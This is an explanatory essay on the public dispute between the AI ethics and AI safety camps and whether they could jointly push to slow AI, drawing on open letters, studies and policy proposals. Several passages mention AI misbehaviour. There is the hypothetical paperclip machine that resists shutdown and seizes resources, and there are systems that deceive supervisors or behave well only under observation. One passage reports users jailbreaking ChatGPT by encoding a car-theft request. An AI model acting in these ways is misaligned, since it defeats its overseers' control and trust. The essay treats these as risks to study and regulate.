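# Should the AI ethics and AI safety camps ally to slow AI?

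## Who are the two camps, and why did they fall out?

Two groups of researchers and campaigners warn the public about different dangers of artificial intelligence. The AI ethics camp works mainly on harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the growth of corporate power. The AI safety camp, which older texts call the alignment camp, works mainly on the danger that people will lose control of future systems far more capable than today's, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Both camps distrust the companies that build the technology. Since 2022, journalists, academics and forum writers have argued over whether the two should join forces to slow AI, which could mean anything from limits on training to a full pause. An alliance would be awkward because the camps have spent much of that time quarrelling in public.

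### What each camp studies

In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Kelsey Piper (2022) used credit cards as her example of an ethics problem. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past decisions, which favoured men. The model may then refuse a woman the credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications, although nobody at the lender intended this. Researchers in the ethics camp ask whose decisions went into the data, which applicants are harmed, and how rejected applicants can appeal.

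The safety camp worries, as Piper described it, that methods of training and oversight will work less and less well as systems grow more powerful, until people have handed the future to machines whose goals they neither understand nor influence. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maker. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which is clever enough to outwit its owners, has a reason to stop them from switching it off and to turn everything within reach into paperclips. It would do this without malice, because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Safety researchers therefore study how to specify goals and how to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check.

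Journalists and academics often call the first set of concerns "near-term" and the second "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that both labels mislead. Bias and inequality are already here, but they will continue for the foreseeable future, and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade, if they have not done so already. The label "near-term" also hints that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters people who work on extinction. The names "ethics" and "safety" have stuck, though they are hardly better. Longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, is a position in ethics, and a man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match has a safety problem in the ordinary sense of the word.

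### Piper's appeal for a healthier field

Piper tried to reconcile the camps. She thought that they often worked on similar problems. To her, alignment was in some ways the problem of bias on a terrifying scale, because in both cases people give decisions to systems that they do not fully understand and cannot always audit, and that lawmakers do not know how to regulate. She thought the systems of 2022 did limited damage because they understood the world poorly and had little access to power. Other teams were working to remove both limits.

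Piper compared the field with climate research, where scientists who study the present effects of warming do not bitterly condemn those who study its long-term effects, and scientists who project the worst cases do not tell colleagues working on heat waves that they are wasting their time. She had heard both kinds of complaint in AI. Bristow and colleagues later catalogued such complaints at length. Ethics researchers accuse the safety camp of putting probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, recruiting from a narrow and privileged set, and drawing attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers reply that their critics offer insults in place of arguments, such as calling large language models "spicy autocorrect", and that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

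Piper attributed the hostility between the camps to competition for limited public attention to the dangers of AI, since groups that compete for something scarce tend to turn on each other. She wanted the two kinds of researcher to stop treating each other as opponents, but she did not propose that they campaign together to slow AI down.

Some on the safety side accept that conclusion but reject the reasoning. They argue that the two problems differ in kind. A biased lending model can unjustly refuse people loans, but it cannot end humanity, while a system that has escaped control and can take nearly any action could do unlimited harm. If that is right, alignment is not a larger version of the bias problem, and solving bias completely might not help solve the control problem. The climate comparison is also weaker, because governments know roughly how to cut emissions and have begun to do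 it, and a climate catastrophe that ends civilisation is at the far end of the range of forecasts. Many safety researchers, by contrast, think catastrophe is the likely result of building very capable AI at all, and they have no agreed solution.

The case for good relations still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on the problems being the same. People with different aims can still trade favours. They can also face the same opponent. Google, for example, had pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, over a paper critical of language models. A company that won't tolerate an employee's warnings about bias, which most people readily understand, is unlikely to be more tolerant of warnings about machines seizing power.

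Attention to AI surged in the spring of 2023, and the quarrel got worse. If the camps were fighting only because attention was scarce, the surge should have eased the quarrel. Piper's explanation can still hold if the camps compete for their share of the headlines, however many there are, but it then gives less reason to hope that the quarrel will pass as the subject grows.

### The pause letter and the reply

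The two camps fell out over *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

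The institute asked whether people should let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda, hand over every job, "including the fulfilling ones", or build nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions concerned things that were already happening or close at hand, and the institute's proposed remedies also mixed immediate and longer-term concerns. It called for new regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks on synthetic media, as well as public money for technical safety research and the tracking of large pools of computing power. However, the text does not mention discrimination.

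The institute cited twelve works, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to support its opening claim that AI poses profound risks. The first on the list is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the environmental harm and built-in biases of ever larger language models. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, which is one of the best-known works of the ethics camp.

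Its authors did not welcome the citation. On 31 March, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already happening and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, and noted that in 2021 they had themselves proposed measures to tell real from synthetic media. But they said the recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the dangers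 they would have put first: the exploitation of workers and theft of data for the profit of a few firms, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also wanted different legislation, and *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (Coldewey, 2023) reproduces their proposals. They said that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. The firms that build and deploy generative systems should be responsible for making them safe and should answer for their outputs. The four authors also rejected the idea of "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They saw the race as a set of decisions that companies made for profit and that regulation could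 shape.

Before this exchange, the camps had mostly argued over which problems deserved researchers and attention. Now each was asking governments to act. The institute wanted to halt a handful of training runs at the frontier because of what the next models might become. The four authors wanted obligations placed on every company that sells a generative system because of what present models do. A legislature could enact both, but the four authors plainly did not see a pause as part of their own programme, and they thought the reasons given for it were themselves harmful.

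Mitchell also made a practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing someone meant claiming their support for one sentence only, and that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), also dated 31 March, took the same line. It suggested a threshold of computing power as the test for "more powerful", listed discrimination and bias first among the harms that AI of any capacity creates, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". This was a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it came a week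 late, and probably few people who read the letter went on to read the FAQs.

Later accounts sometimes understate this disagreement. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the two communities share a critique of unchecked AI, and give as evidence their "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium". They cite no source for that support, and the reply of 31 March is evidence against it. Four of the most prominent people in the ethics camp did not sign the letter and publicly attacked it. They supported only a few of the measures proposed alongside the moratorium.

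### How separate the camps are

Roytburg and Miller have stronger evidence on their main subject, which is who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers, published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After using a language model to remove irrelevant matches, they kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest, just 9.5%, as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Chains of co-authors at most five steps long connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random on the same network.

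There is a gap, though some of the figures make it look wider than it is. The most-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller read as a sign that contact depends on very few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the co-author network, not the split. And 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed. A single keyword from the other list is enough to make an otherwise pure author mixed, so this figure may overstate the overlap, but it does not suggest two populations that never meet.

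Co-authorship is a demanding test, because people can read and answer each other without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) instead examined the contents of 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. The safety papers include preprints from laboratories and individual researchers, where much of that camp's work appears and which Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores by hand. Their initial, independent judgements agreed only moderately with the model's, but agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their judgements.

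By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, meaning they scored low on both scales. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without addressing their disagreements, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other side's framing. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack (1.48% against 0.34%). Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

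Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether a refusal was deliberate. A paper on fair lending probably leaves out runaway machines because they are outside its subject, and much of the 95.4% may be ordinary specialisation of this kind. The topics support this reading. Only ethics papers dealt with facial recognition or with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and almost all the papers on outsiders tampering with the reward signals from which a system learns were safety papers. Yet papers in both fields raised concerns about models that nobody can interpret, benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, and weak governance. The 32 papers that carry on the fight are perhaps more telling. They make up less than one in a hundred, so the fight must take place mostly in open letters, newspapers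 and social media, which neither study covers.

Bristow and colleagues would go further and object to dividing people into two camps at all. They argue that the camps are partly stereotypes, because they overlap and disagree internally, and many people fit neither. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counts three factions where most accounts count two. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut does not fit the usual division. The Future of Life Institute cited her work too, and she too objected, but her paper concerned existential risk. She had argued that present-day AI already adds to that risk by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

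Bristow and colleagues treat the quarrel as real and suggest that its root is a disagreement about probability. Most people in the safety camp think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while most in the ethics camp think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This leads to disputes about urgency, money and proportionate regulation. It also leads to suspicion, because people who find the danger absurd question the motives of those who warn of it. Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they would still differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to the people who are worst off now.

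## Would the same policies serve both camps?

People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe and about whose interests should come first can still support the same law. Some researchers therefore hope that the two camps could agree on policy without resolving those disagreements. This hope predates the 2023 pause letter and was modest at first.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two judges may rule for the same defendant although one relies on the wording of the constitution and the other on its purpose. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a larger example. They recommend such agreements when the parties are unlikely to settle their disagreement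 soon and share an urgent practical problem. The AI camps seem to meet the first condition, since they disagree about how much evidence of a danger justifies action, and even about what counts as evidence. For instance, when a present-day system pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, researchers disagree about whether this is a small-scale version of the control problem or an ordinary fault.

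Ethics and safety researchers can agree on what a rule requires without agreeing on the reason for it. For example, both may support requiring laboratories to consider how others could misuse their research before they publish it. An ethics researcher may support this because a new language model could spread misinformation or help people abuse vulnerable groups. A safety researcher may support it because open publication would be dangerous once systems are far more capable. Stix and Maas expected similar agreement on military AI, where activists and lawyers had already worked alongside the Future of Life Institute. They also expected it on AI-enabled disinformation and on tools that authorities use to covertly shape what citizens see and believe. None of these measures was meant to slow frontier AI.

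Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s as an example of what unity can achieve. These scientists agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed the chance to shape policy. The missile case supports Stix and Maas less than it seems to, because those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and persuaded officials of it. They had agreed on the diagnosis as well as the remedy, which the AI camps have not done.

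Stix and Maas also acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Parties who never examine their reasons for agreeing can't tell how far their agreement extends, and they may disagree on the next question. The agreement is also a stopgap, and settling quickly on one policy might cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer another. Worst of all, the camps may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which anyone can endorse without committing to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want such agreements tied to specific, actionable policies. For example, endorsing a certification scheme with named tests would commit both camps to those tests.

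### The argument from corporate power

In 2023, some people concerned with existential risk argued for a much broader coalition because they saw unaccountable corporate power as the cause of both kinds of harm. Companies choose to build more capable AI systems and give them influence over people's lives, they argued, and both kinds of harm would stop if companies stopped doing so. A handful of firms make these choices with almost no outside check, and Google and Microsoft had both dismissed ethics staff. On this view, the camps disagree only about which consequence of that power is worst.

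The next step in the argument is to assume each camp's view of the technology in turn. If language models are mere mimics, the pursuit of human-level AI is an excuse that brings companies money and prestige and draws attention away from the damage their unreliable products do. If the models are instead close to surpassing people, the same pursuit risks catastrophe. Either way, society would be better off without it. Regulating finished products would not be enough, because research gives a company the influence to push its products through, and because a sufficiently dangerous system should not exist at all, however strict the rules on its use. Both camps should therefore want to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and greatly increase public scrutiny. Limits on computing power, competition law, liability and copyright suits would all help. The advocates were encouraged by the example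 of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which a smaller and poorer coalition had delayed for at least a decade.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy does not follow from it. Banning cars would end both crashes and exhaust fumes, and car makers bear responsibility for both, but people who fear crashes ask for seat belts while people who fear fumes ask for catalytic converters. Similarly, someone who objects to unaccountable power might accept AI development at full speed if an elected government took over the laboratories. Most safety researchers would not, because a public laboratory can also lose control of a system. Competition law could even set the camps against each other. Breaking up a dominant company reduces its power, but it may replace that company's comfortable lead with a race between several rivals, which the safety camp has long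 feared.

By the summer of 2022, some safety writers were already imagining a coalition with trade unions, algorithmic fairness campaigners, opponents of surveillance and conservatives hostile to the technology industry. They hesitated, largely because their camp was on good terms with the leading laboratories. They worried that a public shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies that employed safety teams and listened to them, and that it might let less careful rivals or China take the lead.

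ChatGPT gave them a better argument that winter. OpenAI had trained the chatbot to refuse offensive and dangerous requests by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, but users soon got round the training, for example by writing a request for car-theft instructions in a computer encoding. A company that cannot keep its chatbot from making racist remarks does not control its product, and people who fear racist software and people who fear murderous machines both need it to have that control. This argument is narrower than the one about corporate power but stronger, because it is about a specific ability that the companies lack. But a company might satisfy many critics by patching its chatbot until embarrassing answers became rare, and a more capable system could still learn to behave well only when its makers were watching.

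Another proposal from 2023 was that safety donors should pay for lawsuits by artists and writers whose work companies had copied to train their models. The artists and writers had little money, but they had a grievance that courts would recognise. Courts look at particular damage under existing law, so the donors and plaintiffs would not need a shared theory of AI or a new statute. Later suits could use labour, product-safety and environmental law against other parts of the companies' business. Supporters compared this with an environmental group helping villagers who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view. The group cares about carbon, but delay costs the plant's owner money whatever the reason for it.

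Opponents answered that switching an AI from coal to geothermal power does not make it less dangerous. They also warned that losing a lawsuit can set a precedent that favours the companies, and that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic people inside the laboratories. The villagers may stop protesting once the owner moves the plant to the next valley, and artists may settle once a company pays them.

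### Why people signed the pause letter

The 2023 pause letter provides some evidence on whether people will back the same text for different reasons. In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators in poor countries view traumatic material for low pay and without psychological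 support. He also objected to large companies growing rich on publicly funded science. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction. Concerns from both camps thus led people to sign the same letter.

The signatories agreed much less about what should happen next. Struckman and Kupiec found nobody who would leave AI entirely to the market. Koppel thought even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but asked for the power to inspect training data and methods. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, wanted to restrict public access to the largest models.

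Signing a letter is easy, but these signatories would have struggled to draft a bill together. The letter made a precise demand, yet many of them neither expected nor particularly wanted it to be met. They shared a wish for caution and public attention, which is close to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned against. Struckman and Kupiec also heard almost entirely from signatories willing to talk about it. Their interviews show that one text can attract supporters with mixed motives, but not what would have won over the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors.

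### Different fears, different laws

The main objection to a policy alliance is that people write laws to fit the harm they have in mind. Safety researchers argued over this at length after *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) urged them to consider an obvious response to a machine that might annihilate humanity, which is to stop people from building it.

Sceptics of an alliance said that campaigners who think a machine takeover is nonsense will ask for something like Europe's privacy rules, not for a limit that stops a company from using $10 billion worth of chips where it now uses $10 million worth. Such a limit would be very hard to win, and legislators would not see how it solved a privacy problem. These campaigners might even oppose measures against a disaster they do not believe in. The sceptics preferred to gather evidence of the danger itself. They argued that if AI really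 might kill or subjugate almost everyone, proof of that would persuade governments far more than any cause borrowed from the ethics camp. If the danger is small, they said, no such proof will turn up.

Defenders of an alliance replied that this was a caricature. The movements they worked with wanted companies to stop amassing power through AI and to stop training models on people's data without permission. *Stochastic Parrots* had argued against ever larger models. The sceptics accepted that some of the movements' leaders disliked scaling but doubted that it was a core concern. They pointed out that privacy campaigners had never tried to ban computers, and expected these leaders likewise to choose a feasible rule against a harm they believed in over a difficult rule against one they thought imaginary.

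Someone who had worked on internet privacy since the 1990s then joined in and largely supported the sceptics, arguing that digital-rights advocates care much more about what a model does and how its use affects society than about its size. On this account, these advocates would be poor allies for a simple ban on large models but good ones for work on systems better aligned with human values, because they want to change the direction of AI research more than its speed. A leading defender of the alliance conceded the point about privacy campaigners. The reply to the pause letter in March 2023 fits this account well, since it rejected the idea that the only choice is how fast to develop AI.

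*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay that appeared soon after Grace's, goes further and warns that the wrong allies could make matters worse. Its "neo-luddites" are people such as the digital artists who were then protesting against AI-generated images. The essay accepts that delay could be useful, but argues that AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and that limiting one of these changes what kind of AI people build as well as when they build it. If the artists won a copyright law so strict that companies could train only on works in the public domain, the resulting model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose data they need for alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. The essay adds that bad regulations are hard to replace with better ones.

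The essay makes an exception if very powerful AI is less than five years away. Helping friendly groups to pass clumsy rules would then be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years run out around the end of 2027, so the exception now covers anyone who expects such systems within about a year.

Readers who commented on the essay thought it attacked a position nobody held. An ally can back particular measures without adopting a movement's whole programme, and many artists wanted consent and payment, not a ban on copyrighted training data. One reader suggested that a better test is whether a rule hinders alignment research more than it hinders risky research. User feedback, which alignment researchers need, would probably fall outside the rules artists were seeking. Another reader pointed out that the safety camp is small and will never choose regulations freely, so it should learn to bargain.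 On the other side, some feared copyright limits would slow careful Western projects but not less careful foreign ones. Others thought that systems learn human values by imitating people, and would learn them worse from a narrower range of human writing. The author answered that the essay asked for care, not for a refusal of all collaboration.

These replies weaken the case against alliances in general, but not the demand that anyone proposing an alliance specify the rule and work out its effects.

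### Three policies put to the test

A cap on training compute would limit the total amount of calculation a developer may use to train a model. The policy follows almost directly from the safety camp's premise, because computing power is one of the main inputs to a model's capability. The ethics camp has weaker reasons to support it, mainly energy use and the power of firms that can afford huge training runs. Any cap aimed at frontier AI would still allow small models that screen job applicants or match faces.

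Such a cap would slow frontier AI at first, but less and less if it stayed fixed. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a developer at the cap could match a model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted computation. A tight cap might even speed up these efficiency gains by turning researchers' attention to algorithms, and lifting it suddenly could allow several years of progress at once. The safety camp would consider the cap sufficient only if it bound every serious developer, tightened as algorithms improved, and lasted until people knew how to control what they were building. The ethics camp would not consider any cap sufficient, since it would leave today's products on the market.

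A consent rule for training data nearly reverses the positions. If companies may train only on work and personal information whose owners have agreed, artists regain a say over their work and ordinary people over their personal information. An ethics researcher can support that whether or not it slows frontier AI. A safety researcher has to hope that it also slows development, which is uncertain. Collecting permissions takes time and money, but companies can buy licences, rely on the terms that users accept, or train on text generated by other models. The richest companies would find this easiest, so a rule meant to protect people from corporate power might entrench the largest firms.

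A rule requiring genuine consent and fair payment for data might satisfy artists. The rest of the ethics camp would still have to deal with discrimination and surveillance. A lender, for example, can collect every record with permission and still refuse loans to women. The rule could never be enough for the safety camp, because a model trained entirely on licensed data can still escape control.

Requiring companies to show that a system is safe before release looks the most promising of these policies, because both camps' premises directly support it. It would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug regulation does. But the two camps would want different tests. Ethics researchers would want error rates for different groups, records of the training data, and a way for people to contest decisions, for modest systems as well as powerful ones. Safety researchers would want evidence that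 a system will not deceive its supervisors or resist being switched off. They would also object to tying the requirement to release, since a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without selling it.

How much the duty slowed frontier AI would depend on these details. An easy test at the point of sale would delay revenue by a few weeks. A demanding test required before a large training run might prevent the run, particularly if nobody yet knew how to tell a well-behaved system from one that behaves well only under observation. The ethics camp could consider the test at the point of sale sufficient if it measured the right harms and the company remained liable afterwards. The safety camp would insist on the test before training. Both camps would support a bill that merely required AI to be "safe", but this would only postpone their dispute until a regulator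 had to publish the tests.

The camps could also bargain, each supporting a measure it cares little about in return for help with its own. This differs from an incompletely theorized agreement, in which both sides want the same measure. A joint campaign for a compute cap and a consent rule would be a bargain. It could work provided neither measure damaged what the other camp was trying to protect, and the camp that won its law first kept campaigning for the other's.

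## Can ethics researchers trust an alliance built on fear of extinction?

An alliance depends on trust, and many ethics researchers do not trust the safety camp. Some think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Others think it promotes the companies that both camps distrust. A few believe that safety campaigners want much the same future as those companies and will resume building it once they feel safe.

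### The distraction charge

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. Bristow and colleagues recount that critics of the pause letter had already made the same complaint. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. *AI and the falling sky* adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products.

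The charge that warnings of extinction distract from bias and surveillance is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle settle it. Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who says his own contributions lie mostly on the safety side, describes two possibilities in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. If the amount of attention given to AI's effects on society is fixed, whatever one camp gains, the other loses. But the warnings might make people care more about AI in general, and some of that interest could extend to bias and surveillance.

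Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, half of them on each camp's concerns. If the safety camp's share rises to 70%, the ethics camp drops from 50 articles to 30 if the total stays the same, but rises to 60 if the total doubles. Newspapers can make room by dropping stories about something else. Parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have annual budgets, so the total attention or money they can give to these concerns may be closer to fixed.

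Late in 2023, an AI governance worker closer to the safety camp collected the available evidence. Funders had not abandoned the ethics camp. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, following an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive".

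The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the charge better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

The same reviewer also estimated how Google searches on different subjects moved together. When searches about extinction risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1, and most other estimates were too close to zero to mean much. The reviewer controlled for general interest in AI but assumed that no other common cause drove both sets of searches, and admits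 that this is unlikely.

All of this evidence lacks a comparison, because nobody knows how much money and attention the ethics camp would have received in 2023 if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT had made every AI subject more popular. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the grants awarded that summer may reflect earlier priorities.

Friedrich, in *Are AI Safety and AI Ethics Memetic Rivals*, ran a small experiment as a four-week course project in autumn 2023. In it, 82 students answered questions about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias on any measure, and they gave somewhat more support to policies against it. Thinking about bias first had no significant effect on views about safety. With so few respondents, one positive result among several comparisons could easily be luck.

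Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on a much larger scale. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States but including 1,500 from Britain, for three online experiments. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

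The extinction headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and, less certainly, by 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

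One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.11 points. The margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.2 points but not 0.4. Any effect on public opinion is probably small. Sympathy for the safety camp doesn't explain this finding either. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the finding but complains that Hoes announced it with a phrase about "sci-fi doom".

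However, participants could give high ratings to both bias and extinction, while a senator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. None of these experiments tested legislators or funders making that choice, and none followed readers through months of coverage. The distraction charge looks wrong as a claim about what the public worries about. Buolamwini's version, about money and legislators' time, is still open, and the British summit is a reason to take it seriously.

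Warnings about extinction may not distract the public much, because the subject does not move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. This gives the ethics camp a practical reason to refuse an alliance whose main message is extinction. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, also thinks that such warnings are often remote from people's material lives, as is bias when experts present it as a technical problem. It would rather campaign on data centres, wages and prices.

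### The hype objection

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, make a harsher complaint in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens with a meeting in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI destroying humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast these numbers with the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. They call p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people looking at imaginary disasters and makes the companies seem almost godlike, since only a very powerful machine could end the world.

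In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender describes "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of the same coin. Both say that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and they disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* calls this "critihype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's claims. Warning that a system might kill everyone also makes it sound capable enough to do office work. The essay adds that the laboratories' main alignment method, rewarding a chatbot for good answers, is just what a company would do to make a product that people will buy. Bender still held her view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports.

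The objection also concerns regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender describe how hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on the risk of extinction. AI executives then met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless and directed at theoretical dangers. They also accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that point regulators at imaginary scenarios. The Gradient adds that OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules while publicly calling for government involvement. A company that helps write the rules can write them to suit itself, which economists call regulatory capture.

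A warning can be good for business and still be true. A manufacturer who says that his missile could flatten a city is advertising it, but he may also be right. To show that the warnings are *only* advertising, the critics must also show that the systems are weak. The article in Scientific American argues that they are by comparing language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and by denying that the models can reason. That description has become much less accurate as the models have improved. The companies' interests also differ. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) list Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, alongside Gebru among the prominent people who called extinction talk a distraction. If such talk simply sold AI, Meta would have had good reason to join in.

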